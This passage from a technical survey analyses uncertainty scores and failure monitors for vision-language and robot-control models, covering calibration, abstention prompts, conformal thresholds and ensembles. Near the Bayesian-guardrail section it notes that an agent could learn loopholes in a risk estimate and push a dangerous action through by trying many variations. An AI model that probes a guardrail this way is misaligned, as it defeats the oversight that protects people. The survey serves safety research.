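where wₖ is the share of answers in group k and d(k, j) is the distance in meaning between typical answers from the two groups. If seven answers are "pouch" and three are "bag", at a distance of 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21. VSE leaves the question unchanged, because rewording it tends to swamp the effect of the image. When Ta and colleagues varied both, the answers grouped more by wording than by image in all four models they examined.

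The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers. A-OKVQA and OKVQA are ordinary sets of questions that require outside knowledge. VLMs-are-biased consists of misleading images that can lead a model to answer from memory.

| Data set | Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
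| OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.663 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 0.503 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs-are-biased | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Stated confidence was close to chance on VILP and did worse than semantic entropy in every row. VSE was best throughout, but its lead varied a lot. On VILP, it raised the AUROC by 0.115 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by only 0.005 for Gemma3-4B. Even the higher of the two VILP results, 0.665, leaves many confident mistakes undetected.

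Most of the gain comes from adding noise to the images rather than from the new formula. On A-OKVQA, ordinary semantic entropy computed from noisy images reached 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.775 for Gemma3-4B.

Whether the noise reveals ambiguity in the image is less clear. On A-OKVQA, Ta and colleagues added noise only inside the regions showing the objects in question, or only outside them. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside and 0.752 with noise outside, compared with 0.711 for their formula without noise. Noise in the irrelevant parts of the image therefore gave about half the improvement of noise in the relevant parts. VSE seems to measure partly how ambiguous the object is and partly how easily any disturbance changes the answer, both of which help predict errors.

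### Telling the model that it may abstain

Changing the prompt is a much simpler remedy for some failures. Wang and Nalisnick asked several VLMs to sort 1,000 noisy ImageNet photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy fell as the noise increased, because most models kept guessing. When the prompt told them to answer "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous, they rejected more images as the noise increased and were much more accurate on the rest. Newer and larger models often declined to classify unclear images without being told to.

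Allowing the model to answer "unknown" also helped with images unrelated to the task. When Wang and Nalisnick showed a small Qwen model a drawing of random lines and asked whether the heart trace was normal, it described a regular rhythm and answered "normal". When the prompt allowed "unknown", it replied that the picture did not look like a heart trace. Some apparent overconfidence may therefore result from prompts that give the model no option to express uncertainty. In the published version, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), Wang and Nalisnick report near-perfect robustness in several settings with natural images.

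The remedy failed on specialist images such as galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to the models lacking the knowledge to identify what was ambiguous, and their test of captions supports this explanation. When they sampled several descriptions of a noisy photograph, the descriptions varied widely, as they should. But for a galaxy whose spiral arms human annotators disagreed about, the descriptions were all much alike, so sampling could not reveal the uncertainty.

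These results can be reconciled with the clinical ones. Any model trained on many photographs can easily detect heavy noise, while VILP's images are sharp and mislead in other ways. The clinical models could also choose "none of the options is correct" when it was listed, but they rarely did. Allowing a model to abstain helps when it can detect that an image is unclear, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

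Prompting a model to abstain also produces a yes-or-no decision instead of a score. A hospital that wanted a lower error rate would have no threshold to adjust, so it would have to reword the prompt and measure the error rate again.

### FUSE and the name "epistemic"

*FUSE* is the most explicit attempt to give sampled answers a Bayesian interpretation. It assumes each question has a hidden level of uncertainty u and estimates u from two sources.

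The first source is the input. Gaussian processes turn CLIP's image and text vectors into probability distributions, and FUSE summarises their width in a number s. The prior for u is a Gaussian with mean m₀ = α₀ + β₀s and variance σ₀².

The second source is a set of n = 50 sampled answers. FUSE takes the language model's internal vector at the end of each answer and computes V, the logarithm of the determinant of the table of products between these vectors. V grows with the volume that the vectors span, so varied answers give a high V. If the vectors follow a Gaussian whose variance is proportional to eᵘ, then V is approximately Gaussian with mean a + nu and variance τ², where a and τ² follow from n and the length of the vectors. Bayes' rule then gives u a posterior mean of

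(m₀/σ₀² + n(V − a)/τ²) / (1/σ₀² + n²/τ²)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean m₀ and the estimate from the answers, (V − a)/n. The final score adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation.

The table gives the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5. UMPIRE is a competing method that also measures the variety of sampled answers.

| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
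| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| FUSE, input only | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| FUSE, answers only | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| FUSE, combined | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

The combined score had the highest AUROC on all three data sets, and its ECE was only about 4 points. But the input part alone ranked answers backwards, giving higher uncertainty to questions the model got right. A negative β₀ would correct this ranking, though wider distributions would then indicate less uncertainty, which contradicts the idea that their width measures ambiguity in the input.

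The formula also makes it hard to see how the input could matter so much. The vectors in LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter language model have 5,120 entries, so with 50 answers τ² is about 0.02 and the answers get a weight n²/τ² of roughly 127,000. The prior would have equal weight only if σ₀ were about 0.003, that is, if the image and question alone predicted the variance of the answers to within about 0.3%. With any realistic σ₀, the combined score should rank questions almost exactly as the answers alone do. The reported gain of 0.03 on VQAv2 therefore probably depends on something in the implementation that is not in the formula.

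A smaller discrepancy supports the same conclusion. The formula gives every question the same posterior standard deviation, so adding a multiple of it cannot change the ranking. Yet removing that term lowered the reported AUROC by 0.003 to 0.004.

*FUSE* calls the variety of sampled answers epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty in the input vectors aleatoric. It justifies this with a version of the law of total variance in which the model's weights stay fixed. But answers sampled at fixed weights can vary for reasons that more training data would not remove. For example, "What could you use this for?" has many good answers, and a perfectly trained model should still give several of them.

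The reverse case, a wrong answer with low uncertainty, is more worrying because the estimate gives no warning of the error. When asked how many calories a meal contained, LLaVA gave the same wrong number in every sample shown, and FUSE's uncertainty was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked when an aircraft was built, LLaVA gave the wrong year, with an uncertainty of 0.03. Another model trained on different data might have given different numbers, but sampling from LLaVA could not show that.

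"Answer diversity" would be a more accurate name for this score than "epistemic uncertainty", and it would avoid the impression that a monitor using the score can detect what a model was never taught. There is a reasonable case for the current label, because a model that has learned to spread its probability over several answers when it lacks knowledge will give varied samples on unfamiliar questions, so variety and ignorance often go together. The AUROCs also show that variety predicts errors. But many things predict errors, including the difficulty of the question, so predicting them does not make a score an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

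## How calibration error becomes monitor error

An AUROC of 0.72 or an ECE of 28 points is not enough to predict how many mistakes a monitor will let through. That number also depends on the monitor's threshold, how often the model fails, and how serious a mistake is compared with the burden of calling a person.

### The best threshold

Suppose a monitor can pass an answer or hand the question to a person. Passing a wrong answer costs L, and a handover costs c whether or not the answer was right. If the answer is right with probability p, passing it costs (1 − p)L on average, so passing is the better choice when

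(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L

Under Chow's rule (1970), the monitor should pass an answer when its confidence is above 1 − c, where c is the loss from handing an answer to a person, as a fraction of the loss from an error. If c is 5%, the monitor should pass answers with more than 95% confidence and hand over the rest. People also make mistakes, and c should include the loss from those. If a check takes time worth 2% of the loss from an error and the person still gets 3% of answers wrong, c is 5%.

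Some consequences are hard to compare, such as using a doctor's time and missing a tumour. Instead of weighing them against each other, a designer can fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a different cut-off. In both cases, the monitor has to rank answers by risk and pass the safest ones.

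Chow's rule uses p only to decide which side of the threshold an answer falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If a model assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 96% of the time, the gap adds to its ECE, but a monitor with a 95% threshold still correctly passes those answers. Miscalibration does harm when it moves answers across the threshold. If answers assigned just over 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, each one passed produces 0.15 errors on average, which is three times both the 0.05 implied by the threshold and the penalty for a handover.

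An overconfident monitor can be worse than having a person check everything. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 answers, hands 200 to a person and passes the other 800 with an average confidence of 98%. The 800 should contain 16 errors, but if their real accuracy is 93%, they contain 56. If each handover counts as one-twentieth of an error, the 200 handovers add 10, for a total of 66 instead of the expected 26. Handing over all 1,000 answers would have given a total of 50.

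Underconfidence wastes people's time instead. If the 200 answers handed to people had an average confidence of 90% but 99% of them were right, handing them over would be as bad as making 10 errors and would prevent only 2.

### Wrong scale or wrong ranking

Miscalibration is easy to repair when the confidence values are on the wrong scale but still rank the answers well. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right:

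| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| A | 0.96 | 300 | 207 | 69% |
| B | 0.99 | 650 | 600 | 92% |
| B | 0.80 | 350 | 300 | 86% |

Model A's confidence scores are too high. Its less confident answers are wrong much more often, as they should be, but answers given 96% confidence are right only 69% of the time. A monitor with a threshold of 95% passes every answer. Labelled examples would reveal the problem, and raising the threshold to 97% would fix it. Temperature scaling can also correct a model whose overconfidence is more uniform.

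Model B's confidence scores rank its answers poorly. Half of its errors have the same 99% confidence as two-thirds of its correct answers, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Once labelled data show that accuracy is below 95% both for the answers at 99% confidence and for the rest, Chow's rule defers every answer.

The table shows the results, with each handover costing 0.05 errors.

| Monitor | Missed failures | False alarms | Total cost |
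|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A, refitted | 7 | 207 | 22 |
| B, threshold 0.95 | 50 | 300 | 67.5 |
| B, refitted | 0 | 900 | 50 |
| Perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Refitting also helps with B, but only by sending every question to a person. ECE is misleading here because it makes A (0.081) look worse than B (0.064), even though A is the model with the repairable fault.

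*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real monitors with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a correction preserves the order of the confidence values, the monitor accepts the same answers at any given coverage, so the correction cannot bring it closer to this ideal. In tests on CIFAR-100 with three image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but hardly changed the gap between the real and ideal monitors. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions can reorder the answers.

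Wieczorek and colleagues found the same difference in a VLM, BEiT-3 base, on NLVR2. After temperature scaling, the AdamW and variational models have similar accuracy (83.5% and 83.1%) and ECE (0.011 and 0.009). At 1% risk, however, the AdamW model can answer 1,161 of 10,000 questions and the variational model 2,336.

More flexible corrections can improve or worsen the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot advise against vector scaling for selective prediction, citing tests in which it consistently lowered AUROC. But it slightly improved coverage at 1% risk for Wieczorek and colleagues' models on VQAv2, so its effect has to be measured for each model.

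Some ranking faults come from mixing groups of questions that have different scale faults. Suppose answers stated at 95% are right 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions but only 80% of the time on counting questions. The monitor then needs a separate threshold for each type of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a similar remedy, with different thresholds for different classes, after showing that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Separate thresholds only work if the monitor can identify each question's type.

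Refitting a threshold also requires enough labelled answers near it. With 100 answers given at about 95% confidence, the standard error of their measured accuracy is 2 to 4 points, which is small enough to detect a true accuracy of 85% but not 93%. Very low error targets are even harder to hit. When Wieczorek and colleagues chose thresholds for a 0.5% error rate on NLVR2 validation data, BEiT-3 base had error rates between 0.33% and 0.90% on the test data, depending on the method.

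Both faults occur in the experiments described earlier. Ensemble variance falls as random feature models get wider, which is a scale fault when the features are Gaussian. Removing the right answer from clinical questions exposed a ranking fault in most of the models.

### When failures are rare

Even a good ranking produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes. If the scores for failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.96, higher than most of the VLM results so far. When a share π of all runs fail, the share of alarms that are real is

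0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

One model's failure rate can vary widely across tasks. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) tested a robot-control model on 12 sets of simulated tasks, and the share of failed runs ranged from 2.2% to 89%. At a 2.2% failure rate, 1,000 runs contain 22 failures. The hypothetical monitor would catch about 20 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be real. At an 89% failure rate, nearly 99% of its alarms would be real.

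At a 2.2% failure rate, raising the threshold until half the alarms are real would cut false alarms to about 1.5% of successes. Assuming the same bell curves, the monitor would then catch only about 65% of failures.

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth using. If a handover does 5% as much harm as a failure, the 118 alarms do about as much harm as 6 failures and prevent about 20. At that ratio, Chow's rule also hands over answers with a 6% chance of being wrong, even though 94% of them are right. But this calculation assumes that people examine the last alarm as carefully as the first. If they start dismissing alarms, they will miss some real failures.

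### Conformal thresholds

Failures are sometimes too rare or too dangerous to collect for fitting a threshold. Conformal prediction can set one using successes alone. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure. For a robot, an engineer would collect n successful runs, record the highest uncertainty score in each, and use the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where

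k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a 10% target, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

This works because a new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when its score is ranked with the original 50. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it holds even if the uncertainty score is inaccurate or the network is large.

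The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have collected. The distribution that Angelopoulos and Bates give implies that the monitor's long-run false-alarm rate would be between 4% and 17% for about nine out of ten such sets. They suggest about 1,000 calibration examples, which would typically keep the rate between 8% and 12%. With 50 runs, using the 49th smallest score as the threshold would give 97% confidence that the rate is below 10%, but the monitor would catch fewer failures at this higher threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) also found in some experiments that stronger guarantees reduced detection.

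The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because it is calculated only from successful runs. If the scores were random numbers, the monitor would flag about 10% of successes and 10% of failures, so it would meet its false-alarm target while missing about 90% of failures.

The same argument can limit missed failures if someone collects failed runs. With 50 of them, setting the threshold at the 5th smallest score would keep the average share of missed failures at 5/51. This would hold only if future failures resembled the collected ones. If the score separated failures from successes poorly, the threshold would also be so low that most successes caused alarms.

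The false-alarm rate can also differ between conditions. If a fifth of runs take place at night, an overall rate of 10% could mean 0% by day and 50% at night. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating separately for each group when equal error rates matter.

Distribution shift voids the guarantee because a new run is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. Suppose the scores of successful runs are normally distributed. If a new camera raises them all by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 39%. If the camera instead lowers all scores by the same amount, including those of failed runs, the false-alarm rate falls to about 1%, but the monitor misses more failures.

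This limits what conformal thresholds can guarantee when used to detect unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses one this way in a safety filter. The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but whether the filter detects unfamiliar ones depends only on the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extension for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers does not. It requires knowing how much more common each kind of input has become, which is hard to estimate for inputs absent from the calibration data.

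### Bounding harm with a posterior

A conformal guarantee holds even if the uncertainty estimates are poor, but it doesn't limit the harm from failures that the monitor misses. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that would bound the probability of harm from each action an AI system considers. It requires a posterior over theories of how the world works, each of which gives its own probability that the action will cause harm. Suppose there are three:

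| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 3.6%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used this average, even though the risk is 20% if theory 2 is true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 0.05, theory 2 qualifies and theory 3 does not, so the bound is 20% and the guardrail rejects the action.

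If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the bound for any action. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, whose expected value never increases as data arrive. The chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. That is enough for the true theory to remain plausible.

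This protection can make the guardrail extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, where too high a reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal prior probabilities. For a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below 1 in 20,000, so even a theory that the data had made very improbable could block an action. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and rarely intervened when α was close to 1. At the higher values, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one.

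Risk also accumulates across actions when the limit applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so even a guardrail that uses the true theory needs a much lower limit.

The experiment used exact posteriors, which is feasible with 1,024 theories. In a neural network, each weight setting would be a theory, and nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Small approximation errors can have large effects on the bound. Suppose an approximation lowers the probability of theory 2 from 0.09 to 0.01 and raises that of theory 1 to 0.98. The average probability of harm changes only from 3.6% to 2.1%, so a test of the average prediction would hardly detect the error. But theory 2 is no longer plausible at α = 0.05, so the bound drops from 20% to 1% and the guardrail allows the action.

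If an approximation understates the true theory's posterior probability by at most a known factor R, dividing α by R restores the guarantee but makes the monitor more cautious. None of the approximations tested on VLMs has such a known limit. For instance, a five-member ensemble gives zero probability to every weight setting except its own five, so no finite R is large enough if the true theory is not among them.

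The proof also assumes that the set of theories is countable and contains the true one. An unsigned forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that checking this assumption for an open-world system would amount to solving the safety problem the bound was meant to address. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and be wrong about rare harms, and taking the most cautious theory does not help if every theory makes the same mistake.

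Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem, along with the possibility that the agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Suppose a guardrail wrongly allows 1% of dangerous actions. An agent that tries 500 independent variations of a dangerous action then has a 99% chance of getting at least one through.

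## Trials of uncertainty-based failure monitors on robots

A robot's failure monitor has to operate throughout a run. A vision-language-action model (VLA) generates new movements many times during a task, each output gets its own uncertainty score, and one high score is enough to raise an alarm. Many recent VLAs also assign no explicit probabilities to their movements. Some use flow matching, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements in several steps. Outputs generated from different noise can vary, but they all come from the same weights.

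### Perturbing the weights of one model

Perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), the method that Lee and Har propose, varies the weights without further training. It copies a trained VLA and adds a random matrix to some of the weight matrices in each copy:

W⁽ᵏ⁾ = W₀ + (σ / √d) A⁽ᵏ⁾ B⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ

The entries of A and B are drawn from a standard normal distribution, d is the length of the layer's input, and σ sets the strength of the perturbation. Lee and Har mainly used π0.5, a flow-matching VLA. They gave A and B 64 columns each, so the added matrix has low rank, like a low-rank adapter. They perturbed only the part of π0.5 that processes images and instructions, changing one matrix in every layer except the first.

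The original model and four perturbed copies receive the same camera images, instruction and starting noise, and each proposes ten successive movements. For each number in the proposals, such as the gripper's sideways motion at the third step, PFD computes the variance across the five models, and it averages these variances. It then averages the result over the last five rounds of proposals, so a brief jump is less likely to cause an alarm. The robot always carries out the original model's movements.

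Lee and Har set a conformal alarm threshold for each family of tasks. They recorded the highest score in each of 50 successful runs under ordinary conditions, then used the 49th smallest of these scores as the threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

PFD is only loosely Bayesian because the training data do not shape its noise. As with training-free Bayesianization, the amount of noise in a layer's output depends on the length of the layer's input vector, not its direction.

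### Results under shifted conditions

Lee and Har tested PFD on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The benchmark changes the objects' positions, their appearance, or the surrounding scene. Lee and Har ran 500 attempts in each of 12 settings, 6,000 in total.

The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones by each run's highest score. Sampling uses the same variance as PFD but gets its five proposals by changing the starting noise. Action conditional entropy (ACE) uses the same samples and measures how widely the gripper positions spread over a grid. Random network distillation (RND) trains a small network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the VLA's internal features from successful runs. The small network's error should be high on unfamiliar features.

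| Change | Tasks | Robot's success rate | RND | ACE | Sampling | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Spatial | 43.8% | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| | Object | 21.0% | 0.604 | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.640 |
| | Goal | 32.8% | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.891 |
| | Long | 11.0% | 0.614 | 0.911 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| Scene | Spatial | 42.2% | 0.927 | 0.888 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| | Object | 75.8% | 0.559 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.803 |
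| | Goal | 51.6% | 0.832 | 0.906 | 0.736 | 0.874 |
| | Long | 70.8% | 0.747 | 0.921 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Appearance | Spatial | 97.8% | 0.968 | 0.844 | 0.877 | 0.947 |
| | Object | 93.6% | 0.630 | 0.848 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
| | Goal | 84.8% | 0.732 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.892 |
| | Long | 66.6% | 0.542 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.878 |
| Average | | | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

PFD did better than sampling in all 12 settings, which suggests that changing the weights adds information. But ACE, which doesn't change the weights, did better than PFD in six of them. How one summarises the proposals seems to matter about as much as whether they come from different weights.

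The monitors did worst when objects moved in the "Object" tasks, where no method had an AUROC above 0.640. A monitor would have been very useful there, since the robot failed 79% of the time. Lee and Har do not explain this result, but one of their examples from another setting suggests a reason. The robot put a bowl where the plate had been during training, not where the plate now was. PFD caught that failure, but if a VLA relies strongly enough on a memorised position, its perturbed copies will all move to the same wrong place, and their agreement will wrongly indicate confidence.

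The thresholds also did not transfer perfectly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that cause no alarm. It averaged 0.760 for PFD and 0.712 for sampling, but sampling was ahead in four settings despite its lower AUROC. On the long tasks with changed objects, PFD's AUROC of 0.878 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.80 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, but the threshold from ordinary runs gave only 0.689.

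Lee and Har also tested PFD on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in a box. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations with a green cup and then tested it with a black one. On 30 successful and 20 failed runs, RND had the highest AUROC (0.948), followed by PFD (0.862), sampling (0.803) and ACE (0.716). With so few runs, PFD's figure has a standard error of about 0.06, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

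The real robot needed a much weaker perturbation than the simulated one. Lee and Har used σ = 0.6 in simulation, but on the real arm the AUROC was 0.750 at σ = 0.1 and fell to 0.400, worse than chance, at σ = 0.3. They chose the strength by comparing successful runs with failed ones, ten of them on the real arm. PFD needs no training, but tuning it requires some failures. The number of copies matters much less. In simulation, the average AUROC was 0.852 with one perturbed copy and 0.866 with four.

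### Failed runs last longer

AUROCs for whole runs can overstate how well a monitor detects failure, because failed runs usually continue until a time limit, while successful runs stop early. When a monitor uses the highest score in a run, longer runs tend to score higher. For example, if the scores are pure noise and failed runs last 220 steps while successful ones last 97, a failed run will have a higher maximum than a successful one with probability 220/317, which gives an AUROC of 0.69.

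These run lengths are typical of one of the tests in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), where all 262 failures were timeouts. Counting steps alone perfectly separated failed runs from successful ones. Another simple monitor, which measures how long the gripper has stayed nearly still, had an AUROC of 0.979 on whole runs but only 0.637 on an early part of each task.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a similar effect in an ensemble of world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. Disagreement flagged the worst quarter of one-step predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. But both disagreement and error grow as predictions reach further ahead, so when predictions for different steps were pooled, the step number ranked errors as well as disagreement did. When predictions were compared only with others for the same step, disagreement's AUROC fell from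 0.77 at the first step to 0.62 at the fifteenth.

Run length probably raises Lee and Har's AUROCs somewhat. It should help all their methods, so the comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the AUROCs themselves. The scores near 0.5 in the "Object" tasks also look worse, since run length alone should have pushed them higher.

### An ensemble of fine-tuned robot policies

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) built each ensemble by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model on the same data in different random orders. They used SmolVLA (550 million parameters), X-VLA (900 million) and FastWAM (6 billion), which is based on a video generator.

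Flow matching gives a convenient way to compare the copies. At each time s between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (a finished movement), a model outputs a velocity u, the direction and speed in which the unfinished movement should change. Römer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the KL divergence between two models' distributions of movements is

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖u₁(xₛ) − u₂(xₛ)‖² ds

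where xₛ follows the first model's path from noise to movement. For example, if the two distributions are Gaussians with variance 1 and means one unit apart, both sides equal 0.5. Averaged over pairs of ensemble members, this divergence is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. In practice the models take ten steps, and the weight s/(1 − s) rises from 0 at the first to 9 at the last. Disagreement about a nearly finished movement therefore counts most.

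Römer and colleagues call their score well calibrated, but they measured the rank correlation between a model's average uncertainty at the start of each task and its failure rate on that task, not the agreement between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM. The best competing score, which measures the spread of the movements that the copies generate, reached 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27. These results show that the score can rank tasks by difficulty, but not that a given value corresponds to a particular chance of failure.

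The largest of the three models had the weakest correlation, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to size. Adding ensemble members barely changed the correlation for SmolVLA. A Laplace approximation of SmolVLA's last layer performed much worse than a second fine-tuned copy and took five hours to fit, compared with half an hour for the copy.

Römer and colleagues tested failure detection on a real robot arm by putting unfamiliar objects in the background of three tasks and recording 152 runs with SmolVLA. They set the detection thresholds using ten successful runs per task without these objects. SmolVLA alone takes 170 milliseconds to choose its next movements.

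| Models compared with the acting one | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned copies | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| One fine-tuned copy | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| One fine-tuned copy, minimal computation | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One randomly perturbed copy, minimal computation | 0.68 | 29 ms |

When computation was kept to a minimum, a fine-tuned copy was only slightly better than a randomly perturbed one. The perturbed copy's score of 0.68 may be optimistic, because Römer and colleagues seem to have chosen the noise level using the same runs that produced this score. Its balanced accuracy fell below 0.46 when the noise in the vision-language part was too strong. Three fine-tuned copies gave a clearer improvement but more than doubled the time per decision.

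On average, the two-member ensemble caught 60% of failures on the real arm and raised false alarms on 13% of successes, but results differed greatly between tasks. It caught 86% of failures at placing a bowl on a plate, with false alarms on 29% of successes, but only 30% of failures at putting a toy brick in a drawer.

In simulation, the ensemble caught 92% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 34%, against a target of about 10%. The false-alarm rate reached 46% when the camera view changed. The alarm thresholds came from runs without such changes, and a conformal guarantee does not hold under this kind of distribution shift.

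Good results in simulation did not always carry over to real robots. ACE ranked second on average in both simulated benchmarks, measured by AUROC in Lee and Har's and by balanced accuracy in Römer and colleagues'. On the real arms, it had the lowest AUROC in the cup test and detected only 22% of failures in the tests with background objects.

Römer and colleagues also used disagreement to decide which demonstrations to collect next. This is a more direct test of epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce. After 150 demonstrations, the real arm succeeded 47% of the time on average, compared with 39% when they chose demonstrations at random. That comparison used few runs, but in a simulated pushing task, selection by disagreement beat the closest competing score in nine of ten repetitions.

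### Monitors trained on internal activations

Another approach is to train a monitor on the VLA's internal activations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VLA-TuG, a recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters. It learns from successful and failed runs, and Google's Gemini labels the moment when each failed run went wrong. VLA-TuG trains on activations from failed runs only up to that moment, so that it learns the signs of an approaching failure rather than what a failed task looks like. It adds 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

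According to the abstract, VLA-TuG's bounds on error rates held on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. A run is one round of training and testing with a particular split of tasks. The baselines are two conformal methods for setting the alarm threshold, and neither uses an ensemble or sampling. The table gives the results for a target false-alarm rate of 15%. An early catch is an alarm no later than the labelled moment of failure.

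| Threshold method | Runs with a threshold | Target met on unseen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early catches, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG's joint bound | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| Highest score per run | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| Time-varying threshold | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 21.9% | 32.8% |

The 86% is six of the seven runs in which the method set a threshold. In another seven runs it set none, because the calibration data could not support both bounds. This is sensible for a safety tool, but it means that the percentages cover different sets of runs. The time-varying threshold met the target in 29% of runs, which is more than the "at most 21%" stated in the abstract. The abstract's figure is correct only for the other conformal method, at targets of 15% and above.

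VLA-TuG's joint bound holds more often partly because it is stricter. On familiar tasks, its false-alarm rate was about 5% in the runs with a threshold, well below 15%. However, this strictness also meant that the monitor caught only about a quarter of failures early on unseen tasks. At this setting, the bound on detection guaranteed only that the monitor would catch at least 15% of failures early.

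A separate comparison by Podolinsky and colleagues includes STAC, a monitor that samples ten plans at each decision and checks whether they are consistent with the previous ones. They scored monitors by how often they caught failures early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that catches failures no more often than it raises false alarms scores 20. When the test tasks required a skill absent from training, the monitor VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and STAC scored 21.5. VLA-TuG also led STAC in the four other simulated tests on unseen tasks. On a real robot arm, however, VLA-TuG scored only 25.8 on unseen tasks, and there was no result for STAC. Podolinsky and colleagues tested no ensembles.

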